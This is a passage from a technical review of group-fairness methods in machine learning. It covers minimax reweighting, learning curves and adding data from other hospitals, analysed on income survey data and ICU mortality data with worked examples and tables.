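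The remaining problem is to find the weights that minimise the highest risk. The algorithm for this, APStar, works as follows:

1. Train a model with starting weights, such as equal ones, and record its highest group risk.
2. List the groups whose risk is at or above the record.
3. Move the weights towards those groups and train again.
4. Measure the new risks on validation data. If the highest one is below the record, save the model and update the record.
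5. Return to step 2, for at most 20 rounds in the experiments.

With the setting that Martinez and colleagues used, step 3 is

new weights = (K × old weights + d)/(K + 1)

where d divides a total weight of 1 equally among the listed groups. K starts at 1 and grows by 1 each round, so the steps become smaller. After a new record, the algorithm caps K at a preset value, which allows larger steps again.

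For a fictional example, suppose the recorded variables are identical for everyone in two groups, so the model has to give all of them the same probability q. The outcome occurs for 90% of group A and 40% of group B. Measured by the Brier score, the risks are

risk of A = 0.09 + (0.9 − q)² and risk of B = 0.24 + (0.4 − q)²

and the best q for given weights is 0.9μ_A + 0.4μ_B. With a cap of 2 on K, the search begins like this:

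| Round | Weight of A | Weight of B | q | Risk of A | Risk of B | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.650 | 0.153 | 0.303 | 0.303 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.525 | 0.231 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.483 | 0.264 | 0.247 | 0.256 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.588 | 0.188 | 0.275 | 0.256 |

The first round moves halfway towards group B and sets a new record. The second goes too far, which makes A the worst-served group, and the third overcorrects. By the sixth round, the weight of A is 0.21 and the record is 0.251. The best possible value is 0.25, at a weight of 0.2 and a q of 0.5. If the groups are the same size, the average risk has risen from 0.23 to 0.25, because the worst-served group gained less than the other group lost.

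The constants 0.09 and 0.24 are noise, which no weights can reduce. Martinez and colleagues show that the same split holds in general for the Brier score:

risk of a group = its noise + average of (p − h)²

Here p is the true chance of the outcome for a group member with a given record, and h is the model's prediction for that record. Reweighting affects only the second term. The more the groups differ in the prediction they need for the same record, the more reweighting can do.

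APStar has not been proven to converge, although it found suitable weights in all of the simulated cases. Each round requires a full training run. A version that needs less computation estimates the probabilities for each group once and then calculates the best prediction for any weights. However, it splits the data between several models, which can make predictions worse for small groups. Both versions need group membership only for training.

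### Income: a gap that reweighting hardly changes

For the Adult dataset, Martinez and colleagues left sex out of the features and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. The post-processed row shows the results with the correction by Hardt and colleagues added.

| Accuracy on Adult | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 92.3% | 80.5% | 11.9 points |
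| Logistic regression, groups sampled equally | 92.3% | 80.3% | 12.0 points |
| Minimax logistic regression | 91.9% | 81.0% | 10.9 points |
| Minimax neural network | 92.1% | 81.3% | 10.8 points |
| Minimax logistic regression, post-processed | 76.0% | 79.8% | 3.8 points |

The minimax method raised men's accuracy by half a point and narrowed the gap by one point, but the results varied between splits by about as much. Three older fairness methods left gaps of 11.6 or 11.7 points, and Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that all the methods performed similarly. Dividing people by ethnicity as well as sex made little difference, with worst-group accuracy going from 80.6% to 80.9%.

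Men are the worst-served group on Adult when measured by accuracy, and they make up 68% of the sample, so ordinary training already gives them most of the weight. Equal sampling lowered their weight to 50%, and their accuracy fell slightly. The usual advice to oversample small groups assumes that the smaller group is worse served, which is not true here.

The second term of the risk is probably small too. It disappears if a given record implies the same chance of a high income for both sexes, or if the record reveals the person's sex. Adult's relationship column nearly reveals sex, so a flexible model can fit men and women almost separately. Most of the remaining gap would then come from unequal noise.

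Post-processing narrowed the gap by adding about 16 errors per hundred women and one per hundred men, which made women the worst-served group. The minimax criterion rules out this unnecessary harm.

If noise sets different limits for different groups, one could also compare each group with its own limit. Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019), in *What is Fair?*, define a group's shortfall as

shortfall = 1 − (accuracy for the group)/(best achievable accuracy for the group)

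and look for a model on the front whose shortfalls are small and similar. If the best achievable accuracy were 82% for men and 93% for women, a model that reached 81% and 92% would have shortfalls of 1.2% and 1.1%. It would count as almost perfectly fair despite a gap of 11 points. The difficulty is that nobody knows the best achievable accuracy. Balashankar and colleagues estimate it by training a model on each group alone, and raise the estimate whenever a joint model does better. A group with few records or poorly chosen variables can then get a low target, and the model can look fair by meeting it.

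### ICU mortality: a large change

The ICU experiment used clinical notes from MIMIC-III, prepared as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The model was a neural network instead of logistic regression. Martinez and colleagues divided the patients by age (under or over 55), by ethnicity (white or non-white) and by whether the patient died. This made eight groups, the smallest with 0.4% of the patients and the largest with 57%.

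| Accuracy on MIMIC-III | All patients | Worst group | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5% | 19.0% | 80.5 points |
| Groups sampled equally | 79.4% | 66.8% | 22.6 points |
| Minimax | 76.2% | 72.6% | 17.1 points |
| Groups sampled equally, post-processed | 75.6% | 65.6% | 19.1 points |
| Minimax, post-processed | 72.4% | 72.0% | 11.4 points |

Worst-group accuracy rose by 53.6 points, while overall accuracy fell by 13.3. Equal sampling alone, which needs no search for weights, achieved 47.8 of those points. APStar added the other 5.8, which is more than the variation between splits.

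The post-processing could equalise only across age and ethnicity, since nobody knows in advance which patients will die. It narrowed the minimax model's largest gap by almost six points, but it did not raise the accuracy of the worst group, and it lowered overall accuracy by four points. The same correction left the ordinary model with a gap of 12.3 points, about the same as the post-processed minimax model's, so a researcher who compared only the gaps would rate the two models almost equally. But the corrected ordinary model was right for only about 50% of the older non-white patients who died and 60% of the younger white patients who survived.

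Three older fairness methods had worst-group accuracies between 25% and 32%. This comparison is a poor test of their merits, because at least two of them, by Zafar and Kamishima, used only age and ethnicity as groups and so were not set up to close the accuracy gap between patients who died and those who survived.

### When the outcome defines the group

Dividing patients by outcome explains most of the contrast between the two tasks. Accuracy among patients who died is the share of deaths the model finds, and accuracy among survivors is one minus the false positive rate. The 80-point gap is therefore mostly a difference between how often the model misses deaths and how often it wrongly predicts them. *Fairness With Minimal Harm*, the same team's 2019 paper, lists the accuracy for all eight groups. Its method was slightly different, since it chose the model on the Pareto front with the smallest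 gap between groups, but its results on these data were nearly the same.

| Patients | Share of data | Ordinary training | Groups sampled equally | Smallest gap on the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survived, under 55, non-white | 5.7% | 99.1% | 86.3% | 83.4% |
| Survived, under 55, white | 13.3% | 98.8% | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| Survived, over 55, non-white | 12.9% | 97.5% | 76.5% | 71.4% |
| Survived, over 55, white | 56.7% | 97.9% | 79.0% | 74.6% |
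| Died, under 55, non-white | 0.4% | 23.4% | 76.1% | 78.6% |
| Died, under 55, white | 0.9% | 32.6% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| Died, over 55, non-white | 1.8% | 21.4% | 66.9% | 73.3% |
| Died, over 55, white | 8.3% | 23.4% | 67.4% | 72.5% |

Under ordinary training, false positive rates differ by at most 1.6 points across the four groups of survivors, and miss rates differ by at most 11.2 points across the four groups of patients who died. Nearly all of the gap in error rates is between survivors and patients who died. The fairness method brought the error rates of the two closer together, but it hardly reduced the demographic gap in miss rates, which fell only to 10.8 points. It also increased the demographic gap in false positive rates more than sevenfold, to 12.0 points.

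The new false positives fell mainly on older patients. The model wrongly predicted death for about 25% to 29% of survivors over 55, compared with about 17% of younger survivors. This is the usual effect of a higher base rate, as 12.7% of the older patients died, compared with 6.4% of the younger ones. Differences by ethnicity were small before and after the intervention, and the smallest ethnic group is too small to measure well. It would have about 100 patients in a sample the size of Chen and colleagues', with about 20 in a test set.

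For a ward of 1,000 patients, the shares in the table imply 114 deaths. The ordinary model predicts 27 of these deaths and raises 17 false alarms. The fairer model predicts 84 but raises about 213 false alarms, so the share of death predictions that are correct falls from about 61% to 28%.

A lower decision threshold makes the same kind of exchange. Martinez and colleagues themselves show that if the groups are simply the outcomes, the best model for any weights is a rescaled version of the ordinary probabilities and requires no new training. With equal weights for deaths and survivals, a true risk p and an overall death rate b, the rescaled prediction is

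h = (p/b) / (p/b + (1 − p)/(1 − b))

This is above 0.5 exactly when p is above b. Sampling deaths and survivals equally often therefore has the same effect as lowering the threshold from 50% to the death rate, here 11.4%. The eight-group version is more complicated because it also weights age and ethnicity, but the ordinary model with a lower threshold would still have been an obvious comparison, and Martinez and colleagues did not include it.

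The rescaled predictions are no longer usable as risks. A patient with a true risk of 11.4% gets a prediction of 50%, and one with a true risk of 30% gets 77%. Adding up such predictions to compare hospitals would give far too many expected deaths. Martinez and colleagues describe their models as well calibrated, but they measured calibration separately within each group, including the groups of patients who had all died. In those groups the death rate is 100% at every predicted risk, so even a perfectly calibrated model would appear badly calibrated.

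Martinez and colleagues treated the outcome as a group because the ordinary model had a high loss on patients who died, and they considered these patients under-served. This choice also counters the imbalance between deaths and survivals, and shows that the method works when the group is unknown at prediction time. They present balancing outcomes as a use of the method in its own right, and in an experiment on skin lesions they used only the diagnosis as the group.

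This is a reasonable remedy for imbalance. A model that misses three-quarters of deaths is of little use for warning staff, and the minimax model finds far more deaths in every age and ethnic group. It is weak evidence about fairness between groups of people, however, because staff could not recognise the patients who will die beforehand and treat them differently. Equal accuracy for deaths and survivals amounts to a judgement about how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed death, which should depend on what staff do after an alarm. The formula for risk also makes a large effect unavoidable here. Within a group defined by the outcome, the true chance p is always 0 or 1, so there is no noise and the weights can affect the entire risk, whereas on Adult they could affect almost none of it.

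### Demographic groups only

In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested worst-group training on ICU mortality without using the outcome as a group. They used measurements from the first 48 hours for 21,139 patients from MIMIC-III and 30,680 from eICU, and defined groups by age, sex or race, one attribute at a time. They compared ordinary training on everyone with separate models for each group, equal sampling, choosing the model with the best worst-group result, and five versions of distributionally robust optimisation. Distributionally robust optimisation resembles APStar, but it shifts weight towards the worst-served groups during a single training run.

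On both ICU databases, ordinary training performed best overall and for every group, including the worst-served. The measures were AUROC, average loss and calibration error, none of which depends on the decision threshold. The data and models differ from those of Martinez and colleagues, so this is not a direct replication. But the result agrees with the eight-group table, where the large gain came from balancing outcomes rather than ages or ethnicities.

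The test also showed that it is hard to decide which group is worst served. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues found that a group's average loss mostly followed its death rate and was essentially unrelated to how well the model ranked its patients. In the Stanford hospital records they also used, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 89 died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 44. A model that predicted each group's death rate for every patient in it would have a cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss for probabilities) of about 0.17 for the older group and 0.04 for the younger. A method that targets the highest loss will therefore concentrate on the oldest patients even if the model already predicts their deaths comparatively well.

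One version corrected for this by subtracting the loss expected from the death rate alone. When patients in the Stanford data were grouped by age, it did the least damage of the five versions but still did not beat ordinary training. The study's main limitation is that it used large datasets, flexible models and groups defined by single attributes. Worst-group training might help more with small samples, simpler models or intersectional subgroups.

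For income, Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo (2025), in *M²FGB*, tested worst-group training on ACSIncome with eight groups defined by race and sex. Their method builds the goal into gradient boosting. While it adds trees, it minimises

(1 − λ) × average loss + λ × loss of the worst-served group

and keeps shifting weight towards the groups with the highest loss. At λ = 1, only the worst-served group counts. The method avoids the main cost of APStar because it adjusts the weights within one training run.

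In the main experiment, the group loss counted only people with a high income, so the aim was to lower the highest miss rate among the groups. Pereira and colleagues found that ordinary boosting could not reach a good worst-group miss rate on ACSIncome at any setting, while their method offered a range of trade-offs between that rate and accuracy. Their method took 2.3 times as long to train as ordinary boosting. The earlier method from *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020), which alternates between training a model and reweighting the groups, took 24 times as long. They left APStar out of the ACSIncome comparison because it was too slow.

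The result shows that worst-group training is practical on a dataset of this size, but not that it is the best way to lower miss rates. Pereira and colleagues compared their method only with other methods that act during training. Lowering the threshold for the worst-served group would also reduce its miss rate, and on the same data, group-specific thresholds worked as well as any other method for equalized odds. The comparison with the earlier minimax method was also uneven, because the earlier method used logistic regression and, on the larger datasets, ran for only ten steps of the fitting procedure.

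Minimising only the miss rate is risky, because a model that predicts the outcome for everyone has a miss rate of zero. On other datasets in the same study, the selected models did this once the worst group's miss rate counted for more than half of the selection score. The ICU experiment avoided this by including survivors among its groups, so false alarms counted too.

A third design defines groups by demographics and states which error it prefers. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (2025) predicts which emergency department patients need admission. It minimises the highest miss rate among intersectional subgroups while maximising balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, over all patients. The reasoning is that wrongly sending a patient home can do more harm than wrongly admitting one, but too many admissions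 cause overcrowding, which harms everyone who is waiting. An ICU study could use the same objective, so that readers could see the gap in error rates between patients who die and those who survive separately from the gaps between demographic groups.

### Training without group labels

Some methods need no group labels, even for training, and protect every possible group above a minimum size. One is blind Pareto fairness, which Martinez and colleagues developed in 2021. *Federated Fairness without Access to Sensitive Groups* (2024) describes it as minimising the highest risk that any sufficiently large group could have, while requiring the model to be on the Pareto front.

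*Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) explains why a minimum group size is enough. Suppose there are 1,000 people and every group has at least 100 members. No group's average loss can exceed the average of the 100 highest individual losses. Lowering that average therefore lowers an upper limit on every group's average loss, whoever its members are. The limit can be far above the average loss of any real group, since the 100 people with the highest losses rarely all belong to the same one.

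The minimum size can come from a survey that protects privacy by hiding whether any particular answer is true. Each person flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands on tails. If it lands on heads, they flip again and let the second flip determine their answer. If a share β of people answer "female", the true share of women is about 2β − 0.5, so if 35% give that answer, about 20% are women.

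Many of these methods give more weight to people with higher losses. Li and colleagues object that extra weight on a person with a high loss achieves nothing if small changes to the model don't affect that loss. Their method instead gives more weight to people for whom an improvement would also reduce the losses of the hardest cases. It can also filter out outliers, which might otherwise dominate the training. According to *BARACK* (2022), methods that have to estimate the groups typically do worse than methods that know them, so group labels are still useful where they exist.

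On ICU data, a method without group labels is likely to select a group made up mostly of patients who died. The ordinary model in the eight-group table makes about 104 errors per 1,000 patients (87 missed deaths and 17 false alarms). Misclassified patients always have a higher loss than correctly classified ones, so with a minimum group size of about 10%, the worst-served group would be these 104 patients, of whom 84% died. The method would start by reducing missed deaths and adding false alarms, whatever the patients' age or ethnicity.

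The same calculation for ordinary logistic regression on Adult gives 157 errors per 1,000 people, 84% of them on men. If most of those errors come from noise, giving the misclassified men more weight will not correct them.

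## Whether more training data narrows the gap

Adjusting thresholds and reweighting groups both redistribute a model's errors. More training data could instead remove the errors that come from variance, which arise because the model was trained on one limited sample rather than another. If variance causes more errors for one group, more data should help that group more and narrow the gap. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2018 by training the same type of model on larger and larger samples. Later studies added data from other years, places and hospitals, which changes more than the sample size.

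### A learning curve for each group

A learning curve shows how a model's error changes as its training set grows. Chen and colleagues assumed that, above some minimum size, each group's error follows an inverse power law:

error of group a = αₐ × nₐ^(−βₐ) + δₐ

Here nₐ is the number of training examples from the group. The first term is the error that more data can remove, and βₐ determines how fast it shrinks. The constant δₐ is the error that remains even with unlimited data, which consists of noise and any bias inherent to the type of model.

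Suppose that, with n training examples from each group, the error is 2/√n + 0.10 for group A and 4/√n + 0.12 for group B.

| Examples per group | Error, group A | Error, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.3% | 24.6% | 8.3 points |
| 10,000 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 points |
| 40,000 | 11.0% | 14.0% | 3.0 points |
| 1,600,000 | 10.2% | 12.3% | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 10.0% | 12.0% | 2.0 points |

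The first tenfold increase in training data halves the gap. The 40-fold increase from 40,000 to 1.6 million examples removes less than one point, and the last two points remain however much data is added.

Chen and colleagues trained random forests on samples of different sizes from Adult, holding out at least 20% of the data each time and averaging over 50 trials. The difference in miss rates between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 rows. They concluded that it may be unwise to sacrifice accuracy for fairness when the sample is small, since part of the gap would disappear with more data.

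Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data from the same survey also gives gaps of about 4 points in the miss rate and 8 points in the false positive rate. With the roughly 26,000 rows used for the main experiment, the gaps had already fallen to 6 and 8 points. More rows of the same kind would therefore remove perhaps a third of the remaining miss-rate gap and almost none of the false-positive gap, which comes mostly from the different base rates of men and women.

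The predicted limits are rough because the first term of the formula tends to dominate at practical sample sizes, which makes δ hard to estimate. Chen and colleagues showed this on simulated data where they knew the true noise. The 40% fall may also be a little too large, because they chose the random forest's settings once, on the whole dataset, which may have suited the small samples less well than the large ones.

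A gap also doesn't have to shrink steadily. Two curves of this form can cross up to twice. For example, 100/n² + 1 starts above 50/n, falls below it at about n = 2 and rises above it again at about n = 48. A group can therefore go from worse served to better served and back as the dataset grows, and a single measurement would not show which stage the model had reached.

Extra data helped most clearly in a third task, predicting ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews. Only 18% of the reviews were for books by women, and the squared error was 0.36 for these and 0.22 for the others. Chen and colleagues fixed the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and increased the number for women's books from a tenth of that to the full 1,939. The error for women's books fell far below the error for men's. The fitted δ, the error that more data cannot remove, was almost the same for both groups,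 so nearly all of the gap came from causes that more reviews could address.

The ICU results were less encouraging. Error in the model that predicts death from clinical notes fell for all five ethnic groups as the training set grew towards 15,000 patients, then seemed to level off. Only some of the differences between pairs of groups became smaller. A gap that persists after the curves flatten has to come from differences in δ, the part of each group's error that more notes of the same kind cannot change.

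### A much larger dataset with a larger gap

A 2021 comparison by Ding and colleagues seems to contradict the Adult result. They trained gradient-boosted trees on their reconstruction of the 1994 Adult data and on ACSIncome from 2018, then compared how many of the high earners each model identified.

| | 1994 data | 2018 data |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 49,531 | 1,599,229 |
| Accuracy | 86.4% | 80.8% |
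| True positive rate, White people | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| True positive rate, Black people | 46.5% | 51.7% |
| Gap in true positive rate | 11.5 points | 14.8 points |

The newer dataset is 32 times as large, yet the gap is 3.3 points wider. The 2018 model identified 5.2 points more of the Black high earners and 8.5 points more of the White high earners, so the gap grew even though worst-group performance improved.

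The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Chen and colleagues varied only the number of rows, all from one survey in one year. The two datasets Ding and colleagues compared differ in year, survey, recorded features and the real value of $50,000. Since the income cut-off affects gaps in miss rates, the change in that value could account for some or all of the extra 3.3 points in the gap between Black and White people.

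The studies also cover different parts of the learning curve. The 40% fall happened with fewer than 10,000 rows, where curves are steep, while the 1994 dataset had almost 50,000. In the fictional example, the gap shrinks by only 0.8 points between 40,000 and 1.6 million examples per group, and a small change in the population or the cut-off could easily have a larger effect.

Ding and colleagues attribute the persistent gap to social inequality that the data reflect, and contrast the income task with face recognition. A photograph usually contains enough information to identify the person, so δ is close to zero for everyone and enough data can close any gap. After researchers showed that commercial face recognition systems made many more errors on darker-skinned women, IBM retrained its system on a more diverse set of photographs and reported a tenfold drop in error for that group. Ten survey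 answers don't determine anyone's income, so some errors will remain however many people are surveyed. This agrees with the 2018 learning curves, which also level off well above zero.

One direct way to test whether more data narrows the gap is to train models on random subsets of different sizes from a single year of ACSIncome. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) did this on a small scale, with up to 4,000 people from South Dakota. Accuracy rose with the number of rows, both overall and for the racial group with the lowest accuracy. The racial gap in accuracy fell from 17.0 to 13.6 percentage points with XGBoost, a type of gradient boosting, but hardly changed with some other models.

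### Adding data from a second source

A researcher who has used all the available data from one place can only add data from another. Shen and colleagues simulated this by adding 12,000 people from California to a training set of 4,000 from South Dakota, then testing the models on South Dakotans. Quadrupling the training set this way lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 3.5 points for four of the five model types, all but XGBoost. In those four, accuracy for the worst-served racial group also fell, by 2.3 to 3.5 points, and the gap between groups did not change significantly.

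This is probably because the same job and education pay differently in the two states, and three-quarters of the training data now came from California. Whether the Californian data improved the model depended on where people would use it. On a test set drawn from both states, logistic regression's accuracy rose from 76.8% with 4,000 training rows to 78.4% with 16,000.

Shen and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simplified formula. If a hospital has n₁ records of its own and adds others until it has n, then

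distance between training and test data = (n₁/n) × d₁ + (1 − n₁/n) × d₂

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the two sources from the patients the model will be used on. With 1,500 of its own records at a distance of 0 and 4,500 others at a distance of 0.4, the hospital has four times as much data, but the distance has risen from 0 to 0.3. Real distances don't add up this neatly. Shen and colleagues prove for a broad family of distance measures that adding a source increases the total distance if that source is far enough from the test data.

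The main experiment used the 12 eICU hospitals with more than 2,000 stays. The models used the first 24 hours of data to predict death, with 1,500 training and 400 test stays per hospital. The share of Black patients ranged from 1% to 53% across hospitals, and one hospital had a death rate of 1.9%, compared with 5% to 10% at the others.

For each hospital, researchers added training data from one other hospital and measured the change in AUROC. Adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUROC at hospital 243 by 0.08 but lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. Differences in age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict how well a model trained at one hospital would work at another.

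A similarity score did somewhat better. The score uses a classifier trained to tell which of two hospitals a record comes from, and it is the average probability the classifier gives to the correct hospital. It is about 0.5 if the classifier can only guess and close to 1 if the hospitals are very different. The score correlated at −0.30 with the change in AUROC when a model moved from one hospital to another, so it explained about 9% of the variation. It needs little data, since scores from 100 records correlated at 0.97 with scores from 2,000.

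At hospital 199, a model trained on the hospital's own data had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar ones lowered it to 0.826. Adding a random mixture of records from the other hospitals left it unchanged.

The effect on racial gaps was much less predictable. The table shows the results of adding the three most similar hospitals.

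| | Gap in accuracy, before | Gap, after | Worst-group accuracy, before | Worst-group accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 443 | 32.9 points | 5.0 points | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| Hospital 199 | 19.8 points | 44.8 points | 75.0% | 50.0% |

The same procedure nearly closed the accuracy gap at one hospital and more than doubled it at the other. At hospital 199, accuracy for the best-served group (the worst-served group's accuracy plus the gap) stayed at 94.8%, so the gap changed only because accuracy for the worst-served group changed.

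Shen and colleagues think small samples are the likely cause, and the hospitals' patient numbers support this. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) lists 42 Black patients, 48 in the category "Other" and 3 Asian patients among the 2,529 stays at hospital 199. A random test set of 400 would contain about seven Black patients and eight in the "Other" category. In a group of eight, a fall from 75% to 50% would mean four correct predictions instead of six. At hospital 443, the "Other" category would have about 13 patients in the test set, and a rise from 58.3% to 83.3% would mean three more correct predictions among 12. The published figures are averages over many models, so these counts are only illustrative, but a few patients could produce both results.

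### When fairness does not transfer between intensive care units

A model can also lose its fairness when staff use it on patients unlike those it was trained on, even within one hospital. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 17,641 MIMIC-III patients from the medical, surgical and trauma units and tested it on 10,442 from the two cardiac units. The model predicted from the first 24 hours whether a patient would stay in the ICU for more than three days. The effects may differ in size for models that predict death.

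The difference in accuracy between men and women rose from 1 point in the general units to 2.7 points in the cardiac units. The largest difference between age groups was about 7 points in both, so comparing only its size would not show that different age groups were affected. Predictions for patients aged 45 to 64 were less accurate than average in the general units but more accurate than average in the cardiac units.

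Schrouff and colleagues then adjusted the predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups in the general units. This cut the accuracy gap there from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, the same correction raised the accuracy gap to 11.4 points and the equalized odds gap from 5 to 16 points. An adjustment for demographic parity also worked almost perfectly in the general units but brought no improvement in the cardiac units.

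Such corrections can fail when patient data are distributed differently in a new place. The equalized-odds gap stays the same if patients with the same group and outcome have the same distribution of recorded data there. For demographic parity, the distribution has to be the same among all patients in each group. Schrouff and colleagues checked which part of this condition failed by comparing the units one type of variable at a time, after reweighting patients to match on the variables that influence it. The units differed in patients' age and sex and, even after reweighting, in their other illnesses and treatments. There was no significant remaining difference in laboratory results, vital signs or the outcome. The reason for admission, which the model had no access to, probably explains most of these differences.

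Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, found large racial gaps in miss rates when they tested mortality models at hospitals other than the ones where they were trained. They trained logistic regressions at ten eICU hospitals on 14 standard first-day variables, with 1,631 stays per hospital, and compared African American, Hispanic and Asian patients as one group with everyone else. The median gap in miss rates was about 9 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ranged from 4.6 to 16.8. The minority group had the higher miss rate in some pairs of hospitals and the lower one in others.

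Singh and colleagues next pooled the hospitals into four US regions and used 5,000 stays from each. They write that this did not relieve the disparities, but the median gap fell by more than half, to 4.0 points. The fall does not prove that pooling made the models fairer, because the training and test sets were also three times as large as before.

Chance could explain much of the difference. Suppose that 6% of patients die, a fifth of the deaths are in the minority group, and a model misses 30% of deaths in both groups. With 1,631 test patients, about 98 would die, and random variation alone would produce a median gap of nearly 8 percentage points between the groups' miss rates. With 5,000 test patients, the median gap would be about 4.5 points. These figures are close to the published ones, so the study gives little evidence about how large the true gaps are.

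### Choosing a hospital by its patients

Tan and colleagues tested whether a hospital can choose outside data that reliably helps a particular racial group. Irene Chen, who had argued for more data in 2018, co-authored both this study and the 2024 one. The experiments again use the 12 largest eICU hospitals, with 1,000 training and 400 test stays from each. The models are logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees and an LSTM, a neural network for sequences such as hourly measurements.

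The study added training data in two ways. The first added 1,000 stays from another hospital, while a control model received 1,000 more stays from the original hospital instead. The second added only the other hospital's patients from the group in question, up to 1,000. The main measure was the change in accuracy for each group.

Overall accuracy often rose while accuracy for some groups fell. At hospital 458, adding data from any other hospital made logistic regression more accurate overall and for White and Black patients, but nearly always less accurate for patients in the "Other" category. At hospital 420, accuracy for Black and "Other" patients sometimes fell significantly, even when the added stays came from the same hospital. More data from the same hospital usually helped, but another hospital's data typically helped more. That comparison favours outside data because it sets the best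 result from 11 other hospitals against a single same-hospital result.

Three rules for choosing a hospital seemed reasonable:

- Add the hospital where the group makes up the largest share of patients.
- Add the hospital with the most patients from the group.
- Add the hospital whose patients from the group are most similar to the target hospital's, according to the similarity score from the 2024 study.

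None of the three properties was significantly related to the change in a group's accuracy with logistic regression, and Tan and colleagues describe the rules as similarly ineffective for gradient-boosted trees. With the LSTM, all three were informative, but only for Black patients. This exception could be due to chance, since the study tested several groups, models and rules. It could also be real, because outside data generally hurt the LSTM more than the other models, so the choice of hospital may have mattered more.

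The first two rules are forms of balancing, which aims to give a small group a larger share of the training data. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* had already shown on Adult that equal sampling can miss the worst-served group, which was the majority in that dataset. *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness* (2024) also reports that over-sampling under-represented groups can increase a classifier's bias against them. Sampling methods designed to produce fair classifiers often over-sampled the majority instead.

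The similarity rule's failure is more surprising, since the same kind of score had helped to select hospitals in 2024. But the earlier correlation was weak and concerned AUROC for all patients, whereas Tan and colleagues looked at accuracy within one racial group, which has only a few members in many of these test sets. Such noisy measurements could fail to detect a useful rule, so the result shows that the rules are unreliable in practice at this sample size, not that similarity is irrelevant.

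They repeated the experiment on MIMIC-IV, with elective, emergency and urgent admissions in place of hospitals. The column headings in the main results table appear to be shifted by one place, because in one row the "Overall" change is larger than the change for any group, which is impossible for an average. If the figures are matched to groups as in the paper's other tables, the averages are consistent, and adding emergency admissions to the urgent ones raised overall accuracy by half a point but lowered it by 1.8 points for Black patients and 4.2 points for Asian patients.

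Even with the right headings, these losses mean little, because the urgent category contains only 17 Black and 12 Asian patients. Neither form of balancing correlated significantly with accuracy on MIMIC-IV. However, each test had only nine combinations of admission types, so a correlation had to be about 0.67 in magnitude to be significant, and the strongest was −0.62.

### Mean discrepancy

Tan and colleagues found a better predictor in what they call mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of patients for whom the model predicts death and the share who die:

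discrepancy = |predicted deaths − actual deaths| / number of patients

This measure limits accuracy. Each false alarm adds one to the predicted deaths and each missed death subtracts one, so the discrepancy equals |false alarms − missed deaths| divided by the number of patients. The error rate is the sum of false alarms and missed deaths divided by the same number. A difference between two counts can't exceed their sum, and therefore

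accuracy ≤ 1 − discrepancy

Adding training data from a hospital with a different death rate can make a model predict too many or too few deaths, which limits its accuracy. If 10 of 100 patients die and a model predicts 25 deaths, at least 15 of the predictions are false alarms, so accuracy is at most 85%. If a hospital where 8% of patients die adds an equal number of stays from one where 1.9% die, the death rate in the training set falls to about 5%, and the model may then predict too few deaths.

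In the eICU experiments, groups with a higher discrepancy had lower accuracy. When adding a hospital's data reduced the discrepancy for a minority group, accuracy for that group tended to rise. This relationship is partly arithmetic because both measures count the same errors. If a model's only errors are missed deaths, the discrepancy equals the error rate, so it has a perfect negative correlation with accuracy whatever data is added.

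A low discrepancy also doesn't make a model useful. Among the same 100 patients, a model that predicts 10 deaths and gets all of them wrong has a discrepancy of zero and an accuracy of 80%. A model that predicts no deaths has a discrepancy of 10 points and an accuracy of 90%. Both miss every death, so neither figure would help a hospital choose between them by miss rate.

Tan and colleagues recommend adding the hospital that lowers the group's discrepancy most. Applying this rule means training a model with each candidate hospital's data and comparing its predictions with the outcomes of the group's patients at the target hospital. The comparison requires only the total number of deaths in the group, not a record of which patients died. In the experiments, these outcomes came from the test set. A hospital would need to check its choice on separate patients, because the best of 11 candidates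 will look better than it is on the patients used to select it.

A hospital with this information could also lower the discrepancy without new data by moving the group's decision threshold until the number of predicted deaths matched the number of actual deaths. Tan and colleagues did not compare the two approaches, so their results leave open whether finding another hospital's data is worth the effort.

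### Combining new data with recalibration

They compared data selection with recalibration, which replaces a model's predicted risks with corrected ones. They recalibrated with isotonic regression, which can create ties between patients but can't reverse their order of risk. Suppose three equally large sets of patients have predicted risks of 10%, 20% and 30%, but actual death rates of 5%, 20% and 10%. The first set's corrected risk is 5%. The other two sets' death rates are in the wrong order, so the method pools those sets and gives both a risk of 15%.

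The correction was fitted to 200 held-out patients from the same mix of hospitals as the training data. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, after adding the best, median or worst hospital for each group.

| | Black, not recalibrated | Black, recalibrated | Other, not recalibrated | Other, recalibrated | White, not recalibrated | White, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
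| Best hospital | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median hospital | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst hospital | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

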